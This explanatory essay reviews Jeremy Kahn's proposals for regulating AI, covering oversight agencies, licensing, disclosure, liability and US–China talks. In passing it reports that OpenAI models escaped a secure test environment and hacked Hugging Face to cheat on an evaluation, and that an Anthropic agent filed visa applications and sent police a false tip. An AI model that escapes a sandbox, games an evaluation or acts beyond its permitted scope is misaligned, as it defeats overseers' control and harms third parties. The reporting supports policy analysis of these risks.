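# Jeremy Kahn's proposals for regulating AI in "Mastering AI" and his later commentary

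## What is "Mastering AI", and what does Kahn want AI rules to achieve?

Jeremy Kahn, the AI editor of the business magazine Fortune, wrote *Mastering AI: A Survival Guide to Our Superpowered Future*, which Simon & Schuster published in July 2024. He has covered AI since 2016, first for Bloomberg and then for Fortune, which he rejoined in 2019, according to his Fortune profile, *Jeremy Kahn*. He is also the lead author of the magazine's newsletter, Eye on AI. In the book, interviews about it and the newsletter, he has argued that governments should regulate AI and has proposed rules for the companies that build the most powerful systems and those that use them.

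### The book

Kahn (2024) wrote *Mastering AI* for readers startled by ChatGPT, the chatbot OpenAI released in November 2022. He set out to answer the questions it raised about jobs, schools, democracy and human survival. After a short history of the field, the book's thirteen chapters widen in scope from AI's effects on individual thinking and social life to its effects on work, business and the economy. They then cover education, art, science, the climate, democracy and war, and the last chapter deals with extinction.

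In *AI could deliver us a superpowered future*, a newsletter about the book written for its publication day, 9 July 2024, Kahn (2024) listed the people he had interviewed: Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg of Google DeepMind, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, along with dozens of startup founders, economists, philosophers, artists and executives. All six people he named had co-founded companies that his rules would bind.

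"Mastering AI" has no chapter on policy, and its conclusion is four pages long. Kahn says in the introduction that he outlines some policies "throughout this book", so readers have to gather his proposals from chapters on other subjects. The introduction also explains why he thinks governments should hurry. AI has more general uses than most inventions, it touches the intelligence that people consider distinctively human, and it spreads faster. By his figures, ChatGPT reached 100 million users within a month, while Facebook took almost four and a half years. That speed leaves people less time to decide how to govern AI before it does harm.

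AI rules can apply to developers, the companies that build AI models, or to deployers, the companies that use them in a product, service or decision. For example, OpenAI developed the language model GPT-4, and Microsoft deployed it in Word and PowerPoint. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, and usually one of the most expensive to train. Kahn begins his first chapter with one, OpenAI's GPT-3 from 2020. Microsoft had built OpenAI a supercomputer with more than ten thousand chips, which ran for thirty-four days to train the model.

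### Complement, not replacement

Kahn wants AI to extend what people can do, and he wants policy to push companies in that direction. He calls the systems he wants "copilots", which help a person do a job, rather than "autopilots", which do the job alone. In an autumn 2024 interview with the data company Alation, he gave the example of accountancy. The United States has too few trained accountants, and he thought a copilot could help someone with a two-year bookkeeping degree do some of the work that public companies need. He thought this might help people who had lost good manufacturing jobs and ended up working in shops and hotels return to the middle class.

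His interviewer, Alation's chief executive Satyen Sangani, objected that professionals acquire judgement over years of practice, and that an auditor without those years may not notice when a set of accounts looks wrong. Kahn replied that fine-tuning, further training that adapts an existing model to a particular task or business, could capture much of this judgement, so that the copilot would coach the novice as a senior colleague does. This answers the objection, but a system with enough expert judgement to coach a novice is also partway to replacing the novice. Kahn's main technical reason for expecting people to keep their roles was that models still made too many factual errors to work alone, and that reason weakens as the models improve.

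Kahn traces the habit of building replacements to Alan Turing, the British mathematician who proposed a test of machine intelligence in 1950. An interrogator exchanges typed notes with a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to tell which is which. If the interrogator cannot, Turing suggested, we should call the machine intelligent. Kahn calls this AI's "original sin". The test measures only a machine's output, not how the machine produced it. It also rewards deceit, and Kahn reports that many AI ethicists blame it for a tradition of testing software on unwitting people. In 2018, for example, Google's Duplex assistant phoned a restaurant, and the person who answered took it for a human caller.

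But Kahn is most troubled that Turing set up a contest. Following the technology writer John Markoff, he argues that generations of researchers then built software that matched or beat humans at some task, and so came to judge software by its potential to replace people. Markoff instead suggested thinking of software as having different abilities that complement human ones.

Kahn therefore wants to change how AI is tested. Researchers have put language models through the bar exam and the US medical licensing exam, and the models have often scored better than the average person. On publication day, he proposed benchmarks that measure how well people perform when they work with AI. In the Alation interview, he said that passing the accountancy exam was not enough and called for studies of accountants using the system, to see whether they got more done and still caught fraud. He asked for the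 same in medicine, and complained that the US Food and Drug Administration can approve a system based on historical data without proof that patients do better. This is among his more practical ideas, because a hospital that buys such a system needs to know how well its own doctors will perform with it, which an exam score does not measure.

Better tests might not change what companies build. Kahn concedes that software that beats humans makes for good marketing. Sangani told him of a billionaire who had asked an AI company for software so that he could employ fewer people, a request that seems to owe little to Turing's influence. Such an employer could use a study of people working with AI to find out how few people the work still needs. Kahn seems to accept that benchmarks will not be enough. He called them a good place to start and also proposed a targeted robot tax on certain firms that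 replace workers with automation.

The rest of Kahn's case is moral and comes largely from Joseph Weizenbaum, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who had fled Nazi Germany as a boy. In 1966 Weizenbaum produced Eliza, the first chatbot, which imitated a psychotherapist by matching a user's remarks to scripted replies or turning them back as questions. People confided in it, and his secretary asked him to leave the room while she used it. Kenneth Colby, the psychiatrist who had first explored the idea with him, maintained that the program was worth having if patients found it helpful. Weizenbaum was appalled that people were so easy to fool. He came to believe that understanding another person depends on lived experience, which no computer has. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), his case against his own field, he argued that software should never make decisions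 with irreversible consequences or replace a person in work that calls for respect, understanding and love. He believed this even when software could do the task better than a person.

Kahn writes that most of these criticisms remain valid. He defines empathy as one person's understanding for another "born of lived experience", which is close to Weizenbaum's definition, and calls it the bedrock of morality. But he asks for something milder than a ban. On publication day, he wrote that his most important recommendation is that human judgement and empathy keep their central role in high-consequence fields such as policing and lending.

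Weizenbaum's argument has lasted better than one Kahn makes alongside it in the introduction, that AI imitates understanding, thought and creativity very well but mostly cannot do the real thing and probably never will. That view is difficult to reconcile with his report two years later, in *Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026), that OpenAI had put online 722 mathematical papers by an unreleased model, on more than 370 outstanding problems, and that some mathematicians were questioning the point of carrying on.

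Such results don't refute Weizenbaum's position, because he never based it on what machines fail to do. Its weakness is that human decisions can lack empathy too, as when an official decides a case without looking up from the file. Colby's reply also still has force for anyone who would rather have the better outcome. Kahn's own benchmark measures outcomes. If a trial found that patients did best when the doctor left the system alone, Kahn would have to choose between his benchmark, which would favour the machine, and his principle, which would favour the doctor.

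### Which risks come first, and how soon

On the book's publication day in July 2024, Kahn listed the risks of AI, beginning with those he stressed that existing systems already posed. These included weaker memory and writing skills, lower wages, more concentrated corporate power, fraud, cybercrime, misinformation and tension between the United States and China. He put superintelligence last, defining it as a hypothetical AI system more capable than all of humanity combined. He called the chance that such a system would threaten human existence remote, "but not completely nonexistent", and wrote that the risk deserved some effort as long as this did not take away from work on more immediate problems. The book has similar priorities, with fifteen pages on extinction at the end.

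The ranking reflects Kahn's forecast for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he has defined as AI that does most tasks at least as well as humans. When Sangani asked him in autumn 2024 when to expect it, Kahn said AGI was probably possible, but he did not expect it within five years, the period he had in view for the book. Some people at the leading laboratories had told him they were certain it would arrive by then. He compared AGI to self-driving cars. Driver assistance improves gradually and a few places have driverless cars, but most people still have to know how to drive when it rains. His main technical reason was that models need many more examples than a person does to learn a subject, and he saw no solution coming soon. He also did not expect an early "intelligence explosion", in which an AI system improves itself at an ever faster rate until it reaches superintelligence.

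By the following spring, the laboratories were predicting that AGI would arrive sooner. Kahn (2025), in *AI industry 'timelines' to human-like AGI are getting shorter*, the Eye on AI newsletter of 15 April 2025, reported that Amodei expected AGI by 2027 and Hassabis expected it in five to ten years. Kahn adopted neither date, but he wrote that his prediction that AI would not cause mass unemployment assumed no AGI within five years. If it came sooner, he wrote, the job losses could be large, because two years would be too short for people to move into new work.

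Kahn also argued that short timelines should make safety matter more, yet companies were giving it less attention. Google had just released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model without a key safety report. Kahn called this a market failure, in which competition leads firms to do what is bad for everyone, and he doubted that Washington would correct it while it saw AGI as a race with China. He concluded that people could only hope the companies had their dates wrong. So his 2024 ranking depended on human-level AI being far off, which he was by then less comfortable assuming.

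In early 2026, Kahn still thought that AGI had not arrived. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, had said that it had. In *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'*, Kahn (2026) replied on 30 March that the best models fell short of the breadth and depth of human thinking. He wrote that they invented facts, planned poorly over long stretches and could not learn from experience as people do, a point close to the one he had made in 2024. He also cited a test by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and colleagues, on which OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 57% against the standard of a well-educated adult, though GPT-5 was seven months old when he wrote.

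Kahn's tone had changed by 21 November 2026. Technology executives were announcing the "singularity", which he described as a hypothesized point at which AI drives change faster than humans can keep up. In the book he had used the word for a single system that equals or exceeds people at almost any cognitive task, so the two uses are not directly comparable. Kahn wrote that whether the singularity has begun may be a matter of interpretation, but that the acceleration is "not up for debate". He cited the mathematics papers and the payments firm Stripe, where new sign-ups had risen 50% in a year.

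Kahn doesn't give a new date for AGI in any of these statements. His forecast from autumn 2024 runs until autumn 2029, and it may still prove right under his demanding definition of AGI, which requires a machine to learn as efficiently as a person. His comparison with self-driving cars has held up less well, because he had expected autonomy to increase gradually and was now describing a field of science that had changed overnight.

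Kahn's later articles also don't put the risks in a new order, though their subjects have shifted. Fortune's list of his summer 2026 articles includes one on OpenAI models that broke out of a secure test environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face, to cheat on an evaluation. The next day he and Emily Forlini published an article whose headline called the incident "a warning shot" and raised the question of whether safety regulation would follow. Headlines are weak evidence of what a journalist fears most, since many are about whatever has just happened. But the incident is hard to place in a ranking that separates present harms from a remote superintelligence, because it involved existing models and was a small example of the loss of control that people fear from superintelligence.

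### What reviewers made of the policy advice

Reviewers liked *Mastering AI* but disagreed about its usefulness as a guide to policy. Publishers Weekly (2024) praised it as a "helpful roadmap" and highlighted Kahn's fairly specific demand that software predicting where crime will occur should have equality as a stated goal alongside accuracy, to make up for racial bias in the data behind it. Kirkus Reviews found Kahn fair-minded and his analysis solid, but saw a "key weakness" in how anyone would devise and carry out his "Goldilocks" solutions. The reviewer noted that Kahn gives government a role even though political institutions have so far dealt poorly with technology, and said his hint that society might agree on limits to AI seemed more hopeful than realistic.

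The criticism is fair to the way Kahn frames the book. He ends by calling for courage, creativity and wisdom. The business blogger Bob Morris quotes these lines with admiration in his own *Mastering AI*, but no legislator could draft a bill from them. "Complement, not replace" also doesn't specify which company must act or what it must do. The criticism is less fair to some of the individual proposals. The robot tax, as Kahn described it to Alation, would fall only on firms that deploy AI and carry out mass layoffs while their profits grow. He chose those conditions because a tax office could check them.

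## How should governments oversee the companies building the most powerful AI?

Kahn wants a national regulator that can see what AI companies are building and forbid some of it. He proposed this in two conversations in 2024, before Donald Trump returned to office. In 2026 the Trump administration began to control the release of powerful models, though not in the way Kahn had proposed.

### Why Kahn does not trust the companies

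At a talk about the book that Fortune filmed in mid-2024, the magazine's editor-in-chief, Alyson Shontell, asked Kahn whether he trusted the AI leaders he had met. "No, and none of us should," he replied. He did not think they were bad people, but they ran companies, and he said the pursuit of profit sometimes leads companies away from what society wants. As an example, he said social media platforms made money by holding users' attention and found that extreme content held it best. He feared that chatbots with the same business model would be addictive.

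Kahn thinks competition makes this worse because it traps even leaders who would like to slow down. He told Alation that autumn that many people at the leading laboratories favoured federal rules, and that a lot of them wanted an AI agency. It seemed to him that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind felt pressure to match OpenAI and wished he didn't. Dario Amodei of Anthropic was pushing ahead as fast as he could while apparently hoping the government would do something.

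Yet the companies tend to fight regulation once someone proposes it. Sam Altman asked Congress to regulate AI, and OpenAI then lobbied against regulation. At the Fortune talk, Kahn harshly criticized this pattern, citing the companies' opposition to California's SB 1047 and the European Union's AI Act. By the autumn he was more charitable, telling Alation that many people call Altman a hypocrite but that he saw a split between the company and the people in it. In his view, the company feels a duty to its investors to keep advancing, while its leaders as individuals would welcome rules that held everyone back at once.

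A race explains why a laboratory will not slow down alone, but not why it would lobby against a law that also slowed its rivals. A company trapped in a race should want such a law most, and SB 1047 and the AI Act both covered OpenAI's main American competitors. The duty to investors is not a full excuse either, since a nonprofit still controlled OpenAI in 2024, and a chief executive who wants regulation can call off his lobbyists. Some of the opposition may have been honest disagreement about drafting, but self-interest fits more of the record, and Kahn has since moved towards that view. In his newsletter of 19 May, *The times they are a-changin'*, Kahn (2026) noted that OpenAI had endorsed an Illinois safety bill much like the California legislation it had earlier opposed. He wrote that OpenAI had belatedly figured out which way the wind was blowing, and did not mention the race.

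Kahn thought Anthropic more genuinely committed to safety than some of its rivals. The company trains its model, Claude, to check its answers against a written list of principles, which it calls a constitution. Kahn told Alation that this worked fairly well, though not every time, but he asked whether a single company should write the constitution for a very powerful future AI. Aware of this problem, Anthropic had polled Americans. About two thirds agreed on a set of principles, but the remaining third, who were more libertarian, vehemently disagreed with them. A government would face the same disagreement, but unlike a company, it can be voted out.

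### Inspection, limits and a law that can change

Kahn first wants regulators to have access to companies' work. At the Fortune talk, he said agencies should be able to "look over the shoulder" of technology companies and see what they are building. Without that access, officials learn about a model when the company announces it, and the company may have been using it internally for months by then. Kahn did not say what inspectors would examine, how often they would visit or how large a model would have to be before they inspected it.

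Kahn also wants limits on what companies may build. When an audience member asked how to stop machines from becoming smarter than people, he said nobody should build a superintelligence until researchers have worked out how to control one. He thought the danger was remote, but he said the only way to prevent companies from building one before then is to look at what they are doing and restrict it.

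This is Kahn's most drastic proposal, and he leaves the hard questions open. Before a system exists, nobody can measure whether it is more capable than all of humanity combined, so a regulator would need a substitute it could check in advance, such as the computing power used in a training run or the results of tests on the previous model. Either measure would sometimes stop a harmless system or let a dangerous one through. Someone would also have to decide when the control problem was solved, and the people best placed to judge would include employees of the company waiting for permission.

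Kahn told Alation that because the technology is young, lawmakers should act now and expect to revise. Congress rarely works that way, since amending a statute is slow and politically risky. He therefore suggested that Congress pass a law of general principles and let a federal agency write the detailed rules with expert advice. The agency could then adjust the rules as it learned what worked, without going back to Congress each time. He did not say whether this should be a new agency, but he told the Fortune audience that the existing Federal Trade Commission could police chatbots whose makers take money to recommend a product.

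Kahn wants these rules to be national. States were legislating because Congress had not, and he told Alation companies should not have to comply with fifty different AI acts. He thought SB 1047 was a reasonable step and said the only really unreasonable thing about it was that California was acting alone.

### Objections to the agency

The usual worry about a specialist regulator is capture, in which the companies it oversees come to shape its rules for their own benefit. Kahn's proposal is exposed to this risk because, by his account, the laboratories' own staff want an agency and could provide much of the expert advice it would need. Large companies can also absorb the cost of complicated rules more easily than small ones. By contrast, Sangani suggested in the Alation interview that a lack of rules helps the leading company most. Both can be true, because a market leader may prefer no rules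 but, if rules are coming, prefer rules that its smaller rivals cannot afford.

Companies can also influence the law before any agency exists. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (June 2026) reported that AI-focused super PACs, political groups that can raise and spend without limit, had spent $43.3 million on that year's congressional races. Kahn generally distrusts the companies, but he offers no safeguard against regulatory capture. Banning inspectors from working at the laboratories for some years after they leave their posts would help, but it would make skilled inspectors harder to recruit.

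Kahn responds to the complaint that government lacks expertise by arguing that an agency can consult specialists and correct its mistakes, whereas a legislature has to get the details right at the start. This is a good argument for letting an agency, rather than Congress, work out the details, but it does not show that an agency could keep up with the companies, which know more about their own models and can pay far higher salaries.

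The flexibility that Kahn likes also gives officials a lot of discretion. If the statute contains only principles, the officials who interpret them make most of the important decisions, and a new president can appoint officials who read them differently. Companies could also challenge the agency's rules in court unless Congress said plainly which decisions it was delegating. General principles are often ambiguous, and in June 2024 the Supreme Court ruled, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, that judges should no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law.

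Kahn prefers national rules, but if Washington blocks state laws before passing its own, nobody will oversee the companies. Trump's December 2025 executive order carried this risk. Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge*, wrote that it told the administration to sue states that regulate AI and to withhold funds from them. They thought it helped industry lobbyists and hurt the consumers and advocates who had spent years pressing for state rules.

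In 2024, Kahn differed from Trump in wanting a federal law that would make state laws unnecessary. He did not want states to wait for that law, since he called SB 1047 a step in the right direction. Sangani gave him another reason to accept state laws. Europe's privacy law had inspired one in California that other states were copying, so a patchwork of state laws can lead to a national standard. Kahn still preferred federal action but admitted he did not know when it would come.

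### From "very little regulation" to licensing

Shortly before the November 2024 election, Kahn told Alation that there would be little regulation if Trump won. Trump's camp had promised to cancel President Joe Biden's executive order on AI, which Kahn described as the only existing federal AI regulation. He placed the campaign among the "effective accelerationists", who want the technology to advance as far and as fast as possible. He thought Trump might even fund a "Manhattan project" to reach artificial general intelligence before China. He expected Kamala Harris to continue Biden's approach and perhaps attempt a comprehensive bill.

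Kahn was right for more than a year. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day in office, and by December 2025 he was also trying to stop states from regulating AI. In May 2026, after a week in Washington, Kahn reported that the administration was turning towards a possible federal licensing regime, which would require companies to get government permission before releasing a model.

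One of the two causes he gave was public opinion. Polls showed that most Americans were more fearful than hopeful about AI, and in one poll two thirds thought the government had done too little to regulate it. Trump's more populist advisers, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, had noticed this and were taking control of AI policy from advisers with venture capital backgrounds.

The other cause was Mythos, an Anthropic model that Kahn credited with superhuman hacking skills. Anthropic had shared a version of it with selected companies so they could find and fix weaknesses in their software. Kahn cited reports that the administration had vetoed a plan to include more companies. He suggested that officials feared the model would fall into the wrong hands, and perhaps also wanted to protect the National Security Agency's hacking capabilities. Bessent was helping to decide which foreign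 banks and financial authorities could use it. Kahn called this an "ad hoc licensing regime", because officials had no general rule for deciding who could have the model.

Within a month the government required an actual licence. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which tells a company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter covered Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models and applied to any foreign person anywhere, including the company's own foreign employees. The law firm called the extension of export controls to AI models unprecedented. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reported that the company shut off all access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, late that night.

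On 30 June Anthropic announced that the government had relaxed the controls. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had spent two weeks working with the company to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026).

Kahn's newsletters on these events were critical. *Decision on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models* (Kahn, 2026), published on 16 June, had a headline saying that the United States now had a licensing regime for frontier AI and "just doesn't want to admit it". *Anthropic's Fable model is back* (Kahn, 2026), published on 2 July, when the models were available again, had a headline saying that American AI policy was "still a mess".

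For frontier models short of superintelligence, Kahn has reported on licensing more than he has argued for it. Neither headline shows whether he favours it, because someone could object to unacknowledged licensing while wanting either a proper licensing law or no licences at all. The May newsletter describes the turn towards licensing without recommending it, and in the 2024 talk he asked for inspection and limits but not for licences. His rule on superintelligence commits him to something very similar to licensing, because a regulator that forbids a system until its maker can show how to control it is deciding whether to grant permission.

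In June, the Commerce Department acted as Kahn had hoped an agency could, quickly and without waiting for Congress, and it eased the restriction after examining the model more closely. But it acted without an AI statute and wrote no rule that other developers could read. A standard such as alignment with American interests could mean almost anything. Companies would also complain about Kahn's proposed agency if Congress made its principles too vague. The department's letter restricted who could use models that Anthropic had already built, whereas a limit on superintelligence would have to apply before or during training.

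Kahn's 2024 forecast was wrong about how much the Trump administration would intervene, but he understood its motives fairly well. He had described people around Trump who saw AI as a contest between nations, and when the administration did restrict a model, it used a law designed to keep technology from foreigners.

### The midterms

In May, Kahn had more boldly predicted that some kind of AI legislation was "almost guaranteed" if the Democrats won at least one house of Congress in November. They won control of Congress, and Chow (2026) reported in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that super PACs friendly to the industry had struggled to turn their money into victories.

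Kahn's (2026) election-day newsletter, *AI is on the ballot in today's midterm elections*, focused on data centres, which house the computers that run AI models. Voters were deciding at least 41 local measures about them, including 21 in Ohio, 11 of which would ban or pause construction. According to the research project Data Center Watch, local opposition had disrupted at least 45 projects worth about $68 billion in the second quarter of 2026. Kahn pointed out that this could hurt the leading AI companies, which were already short of computing power. According to the newsletter's summary, the vote would also set the stage for a possible "showdown" over federal regulation.

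Such local votes are very different from the oversight Kahn proposed. They can slow a frontier developer by denying it computing power, but no one examines its models in the process, and the rules differ from town to town. Voters may turn to these measures when Congress has given them no other option.

The result is weaker evidence of a mandate for AI regulation than it may look. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #85*, reported that one group backing candidates who favour regulation had won all six races it spent money on. They also cited a poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, but more people named corruption or the cost of living. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026), in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, expected the party to divide over AI policy because many different kinds of Democrat had won. The new Congress does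 not meet until January 2027, and a bill will need either Trump's signature or two-thirds majorities in both houses. Kahn's "almost guaranteed" therefore looks too strong, although even a modest law would satisfy his "of some kind".

### Talks with China and the use of chip controls

A limit on superintelligence in one country would not stop a company in another from building it, so Kahn's strictest proposal depends on an agreement between the United States and China. In May 2026, Kahn saw signs that the US government was becoming more open to such an agreement. Trump had just met President Xi Jinping in China, and the United States had apparently agreed to hold talks on AI safety.

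Trump's accelerationist advisers had opposed any such talks because they believed a treaty would hold America back while China broke its promises. They also used the fear of China to argue against regulation at home. Brad Carson, a former congressman who now leads the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Kahn that this argument had lost its force because most Americans worried more about losing their jobs to AI than about China getting ahead. Carson's point may work politically, but it doesn't address the advisers' concern that China would break a treaty. Kahn's other reason for hope was that officials in both countries seemed to have concluded from Mythos that neither would gain if criminals or terrorists acquired such hacking tools, which gives each side its own reason to keep an agreement.

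In the same newsletter, Kahn questioned American controls on exporting AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. He drew most of his argument from Jacob Feldgoise, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, who saw little evidence that the controls had delayed China's military AI. Many military systems, such as those that steer drones or search satellite images for targets, do not need large language models, which take huge numbers of advanced chips to train and run. Armed forces do use language models to support decisions, but Chinese companies' models were only about six months behind those of American laboratories. Feldgoise thought the controls probably did slow the spread of AI through China's economy, because the country had too few chips to run models for everyone who wanted them.

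Kahn therefore cautiously suggested that the United States might relax the controls in exchange for Chinese cooperation on international rules for AI. If Feldgoise is right, America would give up little military advantage, and China would gain something it badly wants. Kahn wrote that the terms of any agreement were still an open question.

The case for the trade has weaknesses. A six-month gap does not show that the controls failed, because without them there might be no gap. China could also stop cooperating at any time, while the United States could not take back chips it had already sold. To rely on a Chinese promise about superintelligence, Washington would need a way to check what Chinese laboratories were building, and China would presumably ask for the same access in America. Kahn's inspectors would then have to work in two countries that suspect each other of stealing technology.

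By July, relations looked worse. Axios' *Nvidia CEO to Washington* (2026) reported that month that Michael Kratsios, a White House technology adviser, had accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of distilling Anthropic's technology, which means training its own model on the output of Anthropic's. Kratsios also said that Moonshot had probably used Nvidia chips, and the Commerce Department was investigating possible breaches of the export rules. Bessent threatened sanctions against Chinese firms that distil American models on a large scale. In May, Kahn had named Kratsios as one of the advisers losing control of AI policy and Bessent as one of those taking it over, but in July both were taking a hard line on China.

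The accusations, if true, partly support Feldgoise, since they suggest that a Chinese company could get round the controls. They also make it politically harder to relax those controls as a reward for cooperation. Axios reported that American officials and executives were also warning about Chinese open models, which anyone can download and run. If the two governments want to keep dangerous hacking tools away from criminals, they will have to agree on which models companies may release openly, because neither government can recall a model once people have copied it.

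## What should AI companies disclose, and when should they be liable for harm?

The inspectors Kahn proposes would see a company's work, but the public might not. He also wants companies to tell people directly when someone has paid to influence a chatbot's answer. His view on who should pay when AI causes harm is less settled. In 2024 he defended a California safety bill, and in October 2026 he warned that making companies liable regardless of fault had "some big downsides".

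### Paid influence on chatbots

At the Fortune talk in mid-2024, Kahn imagined someone asking a chatbot which running shoes to buy. If Nike had paid the chatbot's maker, the answer would always be Nike, and the customer might take it for neutral advice. He wanted a regulator that could call such an answer unfair, and he thought the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, could do it. That autumn he told Alation people should be very careful about any business model that lets advertisers shape answers. If society did allow one, he said, the relationship should be "completely transparent".

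He worries about this because chatbots are persuasive. He told the Fortune audience about Cornell research in which people who believed conspiracy theories talked with a chatbot for about an hour. They came away less confident in the theories and remained so four months later. Kahn found this hopeful, but chatbots can presumably also persuade people to believe false claims. He told Alation it could be very dangerous if the Democratic or Republican party could pay OpenAI or Google to shape answers to political questions.

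Kahn leaves open whether to ban paid answers or only require companies to disclose them. His evidence favours a ban, at least in politics. If an hour's conversation can weaken a belief for months, telling the listener who paid for it may not protect them much.

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in early 2026. It said it would label them, place them below the answer, keep them out of conversations about politics or health, and not let them influence the answer. This is close to what Kahn asked for, but it is company policy, which OpenAI can change. The FTC polices advertising mainly through its general power over deceptive practices. It has told search engines since 2002 to distinguish paid results from other results, and it expects paid endorsers to disclose the payment. A secret payment from Nike would therefore probably be illegal already, so the shoe example is a case for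 enforcement more than for a new law.

Users have less protection against paid political answers, which worry Kahn more. The FTC, the agency he chose, is less able to address them because its remit is commerce. The Federal Election Commission requires disclaimers on many paid political ads online, but it wrote those rules for ads placed on a website or app, not for a sentence inside a chatbot's answer.

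The FTC has started to investigate AI companies, though not over advertising. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) reported in *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents on recent security incidents, as part of a consumer protection investigation. They also reported that the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, would be a vice chair of President Trump's new AI task force. That role would make it awkward for him to judge whether a chatbot's political answers were fair.

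### What frontier developers must reveal

In his newsletter of 19 May 2026, Kahn described SB 315, an Illinois bill that OpenAI had just endorsed. It would require companies building frontier models to establish safety frameworks, conduct annual audits, report critical incidents and protect whistleblowers. He did not say whether he thought it was a good bill.

Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the bill on 6 July, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The firm traces much of it to California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, a year after he vetoed SB 1047. SB 53 also requires safety frameworks, incident reports and whistleblower protection, but not independent audits. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* argues that the three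 states have in effect created a national standard. If so, Kahn's fear of fifty conflicting AI acts has so far not come true for frontier models.

The audits are the main advance. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says they begin in 2028 and that the law sets rules on auditors' competence, conflicts of interest and the publication of reports. A large developer must also give employees an anonymous way to raise concerns, update them monthly on its response and send its directors a quarterly summary. A company that skips an audit or fails to report a critical incident faces a penalty of up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for each later violation, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Those sums are small for a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a model, so the law relies more on embarrassment than on fines.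 And since the developer writes its own framework, it could make only modest commitments and pass its audit by meeting them.

Another limit of a duty to report is that companies can't report incidents they don't know about. Kahn described two examples in October 2026. An Anthropic research agent had tried to fill in US visa applications and had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Neither attempt had much effect, but Anthropic told the authorities only months later, apparently because it had only recently found the incidents in its own logs. The law would therefore also have to make companies check what their agents have been doing, or let an outsider check.

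The White House responded by ordering frontier companies to disclose any known incidents immediately and to help the organizations affected. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, called this the closest the Trump administration had come to imposing a mandate on AI companies, since it had presented all its earlier measures as voluntary. His claim is hard to reconcile with the export licence that the Commerce Department had required of Anthropic in June.

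### SB 1047, as Kahn described it and as written

Unlike a disclosure law, which penalizes a company for withholding information, liability makes it pay for the damage. Kahn discussed liability at most length in the Alation interview, soon after Newsom vetoed SB 1047. He supported the bill overall but had reservations. Open-source developers feared prosecution for what others did with their models. He was also unsure whether a company that bought and fine-tuned a model would be liable. He thought holding it liable would be unfair, particularly if the fault lay in the original training.

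Kahn was right that the bill spared smaller models. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost above $100 million. He was less accurate in saying that many provisions would take effect only after an incident that caused $500 million in harm. In the final text, that figure is part of the definition of "critical harm", the kind of disaster that developers had to guard against. The definition also includes mass casualties. Most duties applied before any incident. Before training a model, a developer had to write a safety protocol and be able to shut the model down. It also had to test the model before release and, from 2026, hire an outside auditor every year.

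The final text also differs from Kahn's account on penalties. He told Alation that individuals at the companies could face personal and even criminal liability. An earlier draft required developers to make statements under penalty of perjury, but legislators removed that requirement in August 2024 and left only civil penalties. The final bill did not make employees personally liable for their company's failures. California's attorney general could sue a developer whose violation caused death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30% for later violations. A company could therefore have faced a large penalty even if the harm was far below $500 million.

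Kahn also spoke of the bill's "strict liability rules", but the bill required developers to take "reasonable care", which is a negligence standard. A company that had taken such care would have had a defence even if its model caused a disaster.

The bill's final text largely resolves his objection about fine-tuning. A firm that adapted a covered model became a developer in its own right only if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million. Few businesses that customize a bought model come near that. His concern about open-source models holds up better against the final text than his other reservations about the bill's content. Below the threshold, the original developer stayed responsible for the modified version, as open-source developers had feared. The bill did limit the shutdown duty to copies under the developer's control, but nobody could say with confidence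 what reasonable care meant for a model whose safeguards any user could remove.

### The case for strict liability

Kahn explains strict liability with the example of a pet tiger that escapes and bites a neighbour. A negligence claim succeeds only if the neighbour can show that the owner failed to take reasonable care, perhaps by leaving the cage unlocked. Under strict liability, the owner is liable even if the cage was sound and locked.

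Kahn wrote in October that the idea was gaining support, and linked this to the run of "rogue AI" incidents and to the companies' own warnings. Sam Altman, for example, was predicting a "tidal wave" of cybersecurity problems from open-source models, which compete with those his company sells. Eastland (2026) reported in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that the Trump administration had embraced liability as a way to enforce AI safety. According to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*, senators from both parties want civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models.

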